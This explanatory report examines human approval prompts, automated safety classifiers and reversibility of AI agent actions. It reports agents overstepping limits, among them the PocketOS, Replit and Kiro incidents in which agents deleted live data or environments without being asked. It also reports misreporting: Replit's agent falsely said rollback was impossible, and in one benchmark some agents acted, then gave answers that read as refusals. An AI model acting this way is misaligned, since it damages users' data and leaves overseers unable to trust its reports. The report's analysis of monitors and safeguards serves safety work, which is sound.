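The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). Auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had dealt with 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

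These figures also suggest that having an employee approve every call, in case the classifier misses something, would add very little protection under these conditions. Auto mode allowed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. Requiring both auto mode and a tester to approve every command would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The decline from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, although testers who saw the command late may also have differed in other ways, such as working faster. Fatigue cannot explain why people missed about five in six dangerous commands near the start. The artificial setting may explain some of those misses. The testers were not working on their own code, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about, and they could reasonably assume that approving a prompt would do no harm. A developer with a year of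 work in the folder has more reason to read the prompts and knows which files matter.

Anthropic also sells the product that did well. Ji et al. and Wu et al. tested auto mode independently, but they did not test people, so the comparison between people and the classifier comes only from Anthropic. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI agents, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. He also points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got past auto mode, and he would rather run agents without access to anything they could badly damage.

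### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant serious damage, such as deleting rows from a live database.

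Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity which the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode's rate was lower at every level of severity that Anthropic tested. These were real users with their own work at stake, so one objection to the study with paid testers does not apply here.

But the percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use, or even which mode causes more of it. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. At the same percentages, about six sessions per 10,000 would be seriously harmful under manual approval and seven under auto mode. Flagging rates could well differ, because auto mode lets an agent work for longer, giving it more chances to do something suspicious.

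Users had also chosen their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes systems, so people who worked on live databases may have been more likely to keep manual approval. Their mistakes would then have been more serious in either mode. Many users on manual approval had also stored broad allow rules, so a person didn't necessarily read every command.

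A fairer comparison would assign users to a mode at random and count serious harm across all their sessions. Until someone does that, we can conclude only that the production figures provide no evidence that manual approval, as people actually practise it, is safer.

### Fewer decisions for people

One could respond to these results by removing human approval. If people stop 14% of dangerous commands and the classifier stops 89%, the prompts take time and provide little protection. This argument is persuasive for routine calls whose effects the user can reverse. A developer who approves hundreds of test runs and file searches is unlikely to notice a dangerous call among them, and will lose little if the classifier makes a mistake.

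The other response is to keep human approval but use it for fewer decisions. In OpenAI's snapshot, a person with an hour to review 720 requests has five seconds for each, but would have twenty minutes for each if there were only three. Anthropic's advice tends to favor this approach. When the company introduced auto mode, it wrote that the change was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked each action. When it made auto mode the default in August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

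People also know what they meant, which the classifier has to guess. The developer who wrote "cancel my job" knows which job is hers. Anthropic's classifier failed mostly by misjudging what the user had consented to, and Ji and colleagues made it fail more often by leaving the user's wishes unclear. The study with 1,053 testers could not measure this advantage, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and the testers had no jobs of their own to protect. It tested whether people recognise danger in the text of a command, which is probably where software has the greatest advantage over them.

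Showing fewer prompts will not be enough, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on. The prompt also has to show what the command would do. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, a command to update a database also deleted three of its tables. Auto mode allowed it, but the reviewer that had a report of the effects saw that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked the command. A person who saw only the command would probably have approved it. Showing people the same report seems likely to help, but Wu and colleagues tried it only with an AI reviewer.

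Claude Code already lets users divide decisions this way. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes "ask" rules, which always prompt the user before a chosen action, such as publishing code to a shared repository, while auto mode handles everything else. The classifier cannot approve the action in the user's place. "Deny" rules block an action outright. A user can also write "don't push until I review" in the conversation, and the classifier will enforce it, but compaction can remove the instruction, as it removed Summer Yue's.

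The classifier's own prohibitions are either "soft" or "hard". A user can override a soft one by clearly requesting the exact action, but no request overrides a hard one. The default hard rule covers sending private data outside the organisation, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Employees can add exceptions to the soft rules, so a rule that nobody may override belongs in the deny list that administrators control.

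For the support agent, the company might allow reading, tagging and moving items to the trash without approval, and send single emails to an automated reviewer. It could require an employee's approval for any email to more than fifty customers, showing the recipients and text in the prompt, and prohibit permanent deletion. Employees would then see perhaps two prompts a week instead of several hundred. None of these studies tested whether people read prompts carefully when they are that rare and concern their own customers, so the company should occasionally plant a bad request and check whether anyone refuses it.

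## Irreversible actions and what incident reports show about them

A company that requires employee approval only for irreversible actions must first decide which actions count as irreversible. An action is harder to reverse the more effort it takes to undo, the sooner undoing it becomes impossible, and the more other people it affects. Moving a record to the trash ranks low on all three measures. If an AI support agent wrongly tells 300 customers that their accounts are closed, the mistake is harder to reverse because some of them will act on the news within minutes.

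*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines an action as reversible within budget *k* if its outcomes can be undone with at most *k* effort. Suppose a company will spend one hour of an employee's time on a repair, and each wrong edit takes two minutes to correct. Twenty wrong edits would be reversible within that budget because they take 40 minutes to correct, but two hundred would not because they take almost seven hours, even though the agent used the same tool for every edit.

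*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes and suggests a permission for each. The last column of the table applies these classes to the support agent.

| Class | What undoing takes | Suggested permission | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act alone | Searching the customer database |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing a private note after saving a copy |
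| R2, compensable | A further action with an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Ordering a part that the supplier takes back for a fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Deleting a record that only the database supplier can restore |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Never act alone | Sending a customer's medical details to a stranger |

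R1 applies only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its owner can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log that lists a customer's old address meets the first condition but may not meet the other two.

The classes rank actions by how recoverable they are, and Waghmare and Sufi don't offer them as a measure of harm. In their scheme, a thank-you note to a customer and an email sending the customer list to a competitor are both R4, because neither can be undone once the recipient has read it. An owner who applied the suggested permissions literally would have to approve every thank-you note, so owners have to consider severity separately when they decide which actions need approval.

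Assigning a class also takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools. When Sufi rated 148 of them again, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. Some tools have no single correct rating. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab containing unsaved text, plain text came back in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not Safari, and text in a formatted editor was lost in all three.

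### Five hard cases

A sent email is the standard example of an irreversible action, but *Task-State Governance* (2026) classifies a mistaken notification as compensatable, because the agent can send a cancellation after it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces compensation to database research of the 1980s, in which a long transaction could be reversed by a further action that offset it. Whether a second email offsets the first depends on what the reader did in between. A customer who was sent the wrong opening time will probably get the correction before she sets out, but one who was wrongly told that her account was closed may already have signed up elsewhere.

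How far a company can undo the disclosure of a secret depends largely on whether it can replace the secret. It can't replace a customer's medical history. An employee can change a leaked password in a minute, which locks out whoever has it but doesn't recover anything they have already copied. Because even a web lookup can disclose data, Waghmare and Sufi tried a rule that treats any call able to send data out as R4 once the agent has read something. On recorded test runs, the rule would have stopped all 29 attack actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a rule that requires approval before every change. It added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The whole improvement came from treating web lookups as possible leaks.

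A payment with a refund window is reversible only until the window closes. Suppose the agent pays $400 for the wrong part, and the supplier accepts returns within 14 days for a $15 fee. The mistake costs $15 if an employee notices it in the first two weeks and $400 after that. Even within the window, the company depends on the supplier to issue the refund and has to manage without the $400 until it arrives.

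A company can't know whether an untested backup will recover a deleted file until somebody tries to restore it. If the file is worth $10,000 and the backup has a 90% chance of working, deleting the file has an expected loss of $1,000. The safe course is to treat the deletion as irreversible until somebody has restored a file from that backup. Waghmare and Sufi's software applies a similar rule to copies saved just before an edit. If it cannot confirm the copy, it treats the edit as R4, and in their tests it withheld every such edit.

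Many small edits can be impossible to undo even when each one is reversible. Suppose the agent recategorises 5,000 customers over a month, while employees correct some of the categories and base discounts on others. Restoring last month's database would remove the agent's mistakes and a month of everyone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this on a small scale. After an agent edited a file and a colleague edited another paragraph, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. Software that compared versions of the file could remove only the agent's edit, unless both edits had changed the same line. It then left the file for a person to fix. In Git, a version-control system, the documented undo command removed a colleague's later change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

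Methods that grade one step at a time also fail on this last case. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each step a reversibility score between 0 and 1 and gives a sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. This catches a single permanent deletion among harmless edits, but a sequence of 5,000 edits that each score 1 also scores 1.

### PocketOS: nine seconds and a lost weekend

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the one its customers were using. Railway hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day, before anyone had recovered the data.

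The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing, when it found that some login credentials did not match. It then mistakenly deleted a storage volume that held production data, though nothing in Crane's account suggests that it had misread the error. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A language model composes such an explanation after the event, so this "confession" is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

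The agent's plan to delete a volume was a worse failure than its guess. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and deleting a volume is an extreme remedy for a login problem. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless a user requested them, but no software enforced this. If the agent had needed approval to change its plan, Crane's team would at least have had the chance to read a one-line proposal to delete a volume.

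To carry out the plan, the agent searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that he had no idea it could also delete data. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. Railway required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

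The backups disappeared from PocketOS's account along with the database, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms, which were his customers, rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the company keeps disaster backups at another site and that the customer has all its data back. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s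 Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained. This report is probably out of date, because it matches Crane's first statement but not what he and Railway said later. The Deep Dive also found no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted at all. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project and that PocketOS's token had the widest access available, but concedes that Railway had not made the choice obvious. The same accident is possible under either account, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work but not in what they can do there. A token created to manage a live service's domains might still have been able to delete that service's data.

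The deletion was therefore reversible with half an hour's work, but only by Railway's staff, and PocketOS did not know that for two days. Restoring the data could not undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday. A delay before deletion would have helped most. Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour delay, but the older API route that the agent used did not. Crane publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes, which would have left almost two days to stop the deletion. Railway has since added the delay to its API.

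### Replit and Kiro

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. According to SaaStr, some database queries came back empty, and the agent responded by running commands that nobody had requested. The commands erased records of 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters, but he had no way to enforce it. The commands reached live records because the app used the same database for development and production, which he hadn't realised.

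The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. He tried anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent's false report, he would have lost the data permanently. Anyone in his position should check the supplier's documentation or call its support staff before accepting an agent's claim that its mistake can't be undone.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible (Fortune, 2025). He announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Of these changes, the separate database is the one that would have stopped this deletion. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode is a true freeze.

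No second person approved the agent's action before the Kiro outage at Amazon in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers let Kiro resolve an issue without intervening. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" of a service that shows customers their cloud costs, and did so with an engineer's permissions. The reports mention no lost data. In the newspaper's account, the engineers had not required a second approval, although Wang and colleagues describe Kiro as bypassing the two-person rule.

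Amazon calls the outage user error. It blames a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader access than expected, and argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that no customer contacted Amazon about the interruption. Amazon's explanation covers how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. Even so, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, a remedy that fits its critics' diagnosis. A reviewer would probably have objected to a plan to delete a live environment, but might not have if shown only a request to fix a bug.

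### Making actions reversible

The bluntest response to such incidents is to refuse every action that can't be undone. Kang and colleagues tried this with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, refusing any change that scored below 0.8 for reversibility. Four of the six models scored higher on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on average. But only eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting improved, and the two strongest models did worse with both the airline and the shop, by up to 0.24. Part of the loss may be because customers often want something irreversible, such as cancelling an order. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they show the drawbacks of refusing more clearly than the benefits.

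Engineers can instead change the system so that people can reverse the same action. Delayed deletion, for example, schedules the deletion for later so that anyone authorised can cancel it first. This helps only if somebody notices in time. A 48-hour delay that begins on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen. The delay must also cover every route to the data, as Railway learned. Delayed deletion doesn't protect against overwriting, since an agent can blank out every customer's phone number without deleting any records.

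Backups help with overwriting too, provided the agent's credentials can't reach them. Restoring a backup is itself risky, and it loses any orders placed since the backup was made. When a Replit user restores a production backup, the older data replaces the current data, and Replit says that getting the current data back takes help from its support staff. An employee who panics and restores the wrong day's copy could lose even more data.

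A staging copy lets the agent make mistakes on data that nobody depends on. PocketOS had one, but the agent used a token it found to reach beyond the staging copy, so credentials and storage have to be separate too. Somebody also eventually has to move the finished change to the live system, which may contain cases that the test data lacked, such as a mother and daughter who share a phone number.

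Narrow credentials limit the damage an agent can do when its plan is wrong. The PocketOS deletion would have failed if the token could only manage domains. But people tend to create broad tokens, because a narrow one takes more thought and stops working when the job changes. Narrow credentials also don't prevent mistakes within the access they grant, so an agent that can edit only addresses can still get every address wrong.

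Spending caps limit the size of a loss but don't reverse it. If the support agent may spend $50 per purchase and $200 per day, it can lose up to $200 in a day, or $6,000 in 30 days if nobody checks. Most caps would allow a purchase like the $31 eggs that OpenAI's Operator bought for a journalist. A cap also has to count future commitments, or the agent could pay $20 today for a subscription that the company can't cancel for a year.

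Two-person approval depends on how carefully both people read what they approve. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, paid testers caught about 14% of the dangerous ones. Two such testers checking each command independently would catch about 25%. Colleagues who know the system should do better, but their checks aren't independent if both rely on the agent's summary. The second approval also takes time, which is a reason to reserve it for changes like Kiro's.

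Delays, backups and staging copies cannot retrieve a secret once it has left the company. To prevent disclosures, the owner has to keep the secret from the agent or check what the agent sends out.

### Why a small share of calls can do most of the harm

Anthropic classified only about 0.8% of the tool calls in its traffic as irreversible, whereas Waghmare and Sufi gave 115 of the 536 tools they rated (21%) an R4, their rating for irreversible actions. The difference is plausible because agents spend most of their calls reading and making small edits.

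Irreversible actions can cause most of the harm even when they are a small share of an agent's calls. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 80 are irreversible, and 1% of each kind are wrong. It makes about 99 reversible mistakes, which cost about $200 in total if each costs $2 to fix. It also makes an average of 0.8 irreversible mistakes, and if each costs $5,000, the expected loss is $4,000. The irreversible calls are 0.8% of the total but account for about 95% of the expected loss.

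Long tasks also give rare actions more chances to occur. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so some agents almost never make one and others make them routinely.

An employee who approved only the irreversible calls would see eight prompts per 1,000 calls, but those eight are hard to identify. A filter for deletions and payments would miss the month of small edits, and one that treated anything labeled "staging" as safe would have let the PocketOS deletion through.

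### What students wanted to approve

People who use agents seem to want them to ask before taking roughly these actions. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, July 2026) reported a study of 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech who were largely new to agents. Each student completed five tasks with OpenClaw, using invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

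| Task | Stakes | Trust | Wanted to be asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment to submit | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stood out on both ratings. All 20 students commented that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still thought the agent should have paused first. Most considered the text adequate. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had asked permission before acting.

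The assignment check had the highest stakes but the least demand for approval. Pochampally and colleagues labelled it irreversible too, because a student who handed in the wrong file could lose marks. But the agent only named the file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything.

The email may have bothered the students because it was irreversible or because it was the only action that another person would see, and Pochampally and colleagues warn that their design cannot separate the two. The students also rated the email task the least successful of the five (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), which may explain some of the lost trust. If visibility mattered most, people may be less inclined to require approval for irreversible actions that they don't see, such as a web request that leaks a customer's name. But they may also care about less visible actions. Eight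 students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without telling them, and several disliked that it had read financial documents unrelated to the question.

Fifteen of the 20 participants asked for better previews before the agent acts. The study did not test whether they would have spotted a mistake in a preview.

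## Whether agents know when to ask

An owner who delegates only part of an agent's work also relies on the agent to judge where that part ends. Suppose the company tells its support agent to clear up duplicate records and to check with an employee about anything unusual. Usually only the agent sees the two records, so it has to decide whether they are unusual. Agents have to make this kind of judgement at every stage. An agent that may only read still has to decide whether a colleague's folder is relevant to its task, and an agent with an approved plan has to decide which changes to the plan are worth mentioning.

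Permission systems remove some of these decisions. If a database account cannot delete records, the agent does not have to judge when deletion is acceptable. An automated reviewer provides a second check on the calls that reach it. Otherwise, the owner relies on the agent to notice when a step exceeds the authority it was given.

### Permission, facts and refusals

An agent that stops may need permission, may need a fact, or may have concluded that it shouldn't do the task at all. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, treats these as separate responses. For the support agent, they might look like this:

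- *Asking for permission:* "May I permanently delete the older record?" The agent knows what to do and how to do it, and lacks only approval.
- *Requesting a fact:* "Two customers are called Ana Silva. Which one has moved?" An employee has already approved the change of address, but the agent can't tell whose address to change.
- *Refusing:* A customer wants her neighbour's order history. The agent should decline, whatever details she supplies.

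The first two are easy to confuse because both end in a question, but "yes" answers only the first. In one of Pochampally's tests, software replied to every question from an agent with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agents acted after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only a third of the questions about timing and 65% of the questions that offered alternatives, because "yes" doesn't tell an agent which alternative to choose. An approval prompt with two buttons has the same limitation.

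Missing facts and missing permission also have different remedies. An agent can often look up a fact it lacks, so better perception should reduce the number of questions it asks about facts. But permission has to come from somebody entitled to give it, however much the agent knows.

### How models judge a proposed action

DelegationBench contains 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. Each of ten models responded to every scenario five times. Most of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs designed to differ in a single feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder, and the proposed action is to remove a thumbnail image. One version moves the image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, while the other deletes it permanently. A model that considers reversibility should act less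 often when the deletion is permanent.

The table shows how much each change altered the rate of acting, in percentage points. The last column gives the same comparison for the majority verdict of three people who labelled the scenarios.

| What changed within the pair | Ten models | Majority of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| The action went beyond what the user had requested | −78.3 to −100 | −8.3 |
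| A mistake would cost more | 0 to −65.0 | −10.0 |
| Nobody could undo the action | −16.7 to −63.3 | −10.0 |
| Other people would see the result | +1.7 to −16.7 | 0 |

Every model acted less often when the action was irreversible, but the size of the drop varied widely. Each model made 60 decisions about reversible actions and 60 about their irreversible counterparts. The two least responsive models acted 10 fewer times in the irreversible cases, and the two most responsive acted 38 fewer times.

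These figures are rough. Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Each feature was tested in only three families of situations. Equivalent wordings of the same decision also changed one model's rate of acting by 52.5 points.

The annotators, three computer science students with a background in AI, all chose the same response for only 79 of the 156 scenarios. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.54 for whether the agent should act at all and 0.44 for which of the four responses it should give. In one scenario, the user asked the agent only to review a calendar for conflicts, but the proposed action was to move a meeting. Every model was less likely to act than when the user had requested the move, but most of the annotators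 would still have let the agent go ahead.

The disagreement means that there is often no shared boundary for an agent to learn, so an owner who wants a particular boundary has to state it. The disagreement also makes the models' error rates hard to interpret, because one of the three annotators agreed with the model in some of the cases counted as errors. Depending on the model, agents acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where the majority would have stopped, and stopped in 19% to 29% of the cases where the majority would have acted.

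A system can also agree with people without using any judgement. Pochampally wrote a three-line rule that looked for risky words and for phrases suggesting a missing fact. It agreed with the majority on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, which gave it an advantage. Even so, an owner would learn more from testing an agent on pairs of similar tasks than from its overall agreement score.

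### Judging an action and taking it

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, without showing them a proposed action. The models could ask the user a question at any point. Every model asked less often than it had chosen to ask when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 40.0% to 6.7%, and the rates for the other eight models fell by 3 to 18 percentage points.

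The agents occasionally found safer actions that needed no permission, but this probably doesn't explain the drop, because two reviewers estimated that about 95% of the calls to the proposed tool did what the original proposal would have done. A more plausible explanation is that the judging test reminded the models about permission by asking whether the user had authorised the action, while the task version never mentioned it. The two tests also used different response formats, so the experiment cannot identify the cause. Whatever the cause, a company that asks an agent about hypothetical deletions before deploying it may overestimate the agent's caution.

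Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for an explanation inside three models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They altered each model's internal activity to make it more inclined to judge that a forbidden action should be blocked. This shifted the model's preference for taking the action only 1% to 4% as much as targeting that preference directly. The researchers could still detect whether the rules allowed an action from the model's internal state as it chose that action. The model had kept the relevant information, but its judgement had little influence on its choice. The experiment used models of 24 to 32 billion parameters and scored their preferences among listed actions, so the explanation may not apply to the leading commercial agents.

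An agent can also ask too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and stop on the other because of a problem such as contradictory instructions or a broken tool. The best of 17 models handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that called for a change and 61.8% of those that called only for a report, so they were no more careful when a task involved changing something.

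In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. By then, the traveller had lost the original reservation. In the tasks where agents could discover the problem only by using their tools, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the warning sign. Liu and colleagues also found that in 2.6% of runs where an agent should have held back, it took the action and then gave a final answer that read as a refusal. An employee who saw only that answer would have no reason to look for damage.

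### When somebody states the limits

Models do much better when a written rule determines whether they should ask. Pochampally tested three of the ten models on 96 cases with explicit policies. A policy might, for example, let an agent reschedule a meeting if every attendee is an employee, unless the meeting is in a protected time slot. The models' accuracy, averaged across cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, ranged from 97.3% to 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. One of the three models was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had almost stopped asking when it carried out ambiguous tasks.

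The cases were short and supplied every relevant fact. Agents follow stated rules less reliably in real sessions, as Summer Yue found with her inbox and Jason Lemkin found with his freeze on changes.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested stated limits on tool-using agents. They gave coding agents harmless requests and counted the runs in which an agent did something the user hadn't authorised. One request was to tidy a folder of temporary files and an old-looking backup, which was the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products tested deleted the backup.

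In 76 hand-picked scenarios in Claude Code, removing a paragraph that spelled out the scope of the user's consent raised the share of runs with an unauthorised action from 0.0% to 17.1% for one model. The share rose by 17.2 and 11.9 points for two others. When the researchers tested the first model on scenarios that also varied other features at random, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Spelling out the scope of consent can therefore make a large difference in some situations but very little on average.

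The software around the model also seemed to affect how often it acted without authorisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an unauthorised action in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that tends to ask before continuing. Qu and colleagues had turned off the permission checks, so the 27.7% does not describe Claude Code as people normally use it. OpenHands completed slightly more of its tasks than Claude Code, which suggests that its caution did little to keep it from finishing them, but the researchers excluded OpenHands runs that timed out.

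### Overstepping under pressure

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called AuthorizationBench. The researchers turned 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions into tasks that an agent could carry out, then added variations for a total of 286 tasks. Each task specifies what counts as finishing it and which actions are unauthorised. In one task, the user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent reported the correct fix, but also posted a reply containing sensitive code through the user's account.

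The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks. Across these 24 configurations and 6,864 runs, agents took an unauthorised action 19.2% of the time. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% by configuration, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

Task success did not show whether an agent had stayed within its authority. Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action, and configurations with higher completion rates did not overstep more or less often than others. A company that tracks only how many complaints its agent resolves would not learn how often the agent exceeds its authority.

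Ordinary pressures caused more overstepping than hostile ones. The researchers compared 87 pairs of tasks that tempted the agent with either a planted malicious instruction or an everyday circumstance, such as a vague request, an urgent-looking item next to the one the user had mentioned, or an approved procedure that took longer than a shortcut. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under the everyday pressures and 17.6% under the malicious instructions. One possible reason is that developers have trained models more to resist attacks than to leave a neighbouring problem alone. For the support agent, that problem might be an obvious error in a record that nobody had asked it to correct.

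Zhang and colleagues' benchmark found that agents exceeded their authority at a rate of 19.2% in tempting cases, which doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect it to happen in one. They built the tasks from known failures, added a source of pressure to each, and deliberately left the unauthorised action technically possible. If one in a hundred everyday tasks were equally tempting and agents never overstepped in the others, the rate in ordinary use would be about two in a thousand, but nobody has measured how common such tasks are. The benchmark may also undercount, because it includes only the unauthorised actions that its designers specified beforehand. *SNARE* (2026), a search for scenarios that elicit overeager behaviour in coding agents, reports a similar rate of 19.51%, which is also unsuitable as an estimate for everyday work.

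Agents took unauthorised actions in 14.0% of the runs where they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. This doesn't prove that asking prevented those actions, because an agent that was cautious for some other reason might both ask and hold back. The user was also simulated, and always answered and refused any unauthorised proposal it recognised. A real employee may not be available to answer, or may approve the request without reading it.

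The three frameworks, which included OpenHands, had similar rates, from 18.1% to 19.7%. This weakens the case for treating the choice of framework as a safeguard, although the models and tasks differed from those Qu and colleagues used.

### Too few questions and too many

Benchmarks of overreach don't measure the burden of unnecessary questions. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for both overreach and unnecessary questions in 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. They found 6,623 reports of agents behaving in ways their users had not expected. In 276 of these (4.2%), an agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 81 (1.2%), it asked when it should have carried on.

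These shares don't show which problem is more common, because people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, they found no correlation between how often Reddit users reported a type of failure and how many participants had experienced it.

The survey gives better evidence about how people regard unnecessary questions and acting without asking. Participants gave unnecessary questions an average severity of 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, one of the lowest ratings among the 23 failures. They considered acting without asking both serious and hard to notice, which is a good reason for an agent to ask when it is unsure. However, participants rated single incidents, and the burden of questions accumulates. An agent that asks about everything can cause approval fatigue.

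There is also evidence that agents limit themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* lists Claude Code's most common reasons for stopping as presenting a choice of approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying a vague request (13%). Most of these are questions about facts or preferences, so stopping to ask them protects users more against misunderstandings than against unauthorised actions.

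Pochampally's results are similar. When a scenario plainly lacked a necessary fact, all ten models asked for it in all 600 trials. But the models were judging a proposed action, and agents that have to act seem to do worse. In *AgentAbstain*, when a detail was missing from tasks the models could otherwise complete, they held back only 37% to 76% of the time. Models stopped more reliably when clearly told no. In 268 of Pochampally's test conversations, a simulated user refused the agent permission, and no model took the refused action.

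### What can rest on the agent's judgement

If an agent's mistakes will be noticeable and easy to fix, its owner can let it decide when to ask. Suppose that in a month the support agent reaches 20 steps an employee would want to approve, and takes four of them without asking. The most cautious model in DelegationBench missed about the same share when judging actions, and an agent at work may ask less often. If all four steps moved records to the trash, an employee who reviews the log can restore them in a few minutes. If one of them emailed 4,000 former customers, the employee can't undo it, even though the agent asked about the other 16 steps.

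The permission system should therefore hold or block irreversible and costly actions whether or not the agent recognises a reason to ask. This also helps when an agent asks too late. If the airline booking tool had held every cancellation for approval, the traveller and the seven models that cancelled the flight would have had another chance to notice the contradiction.

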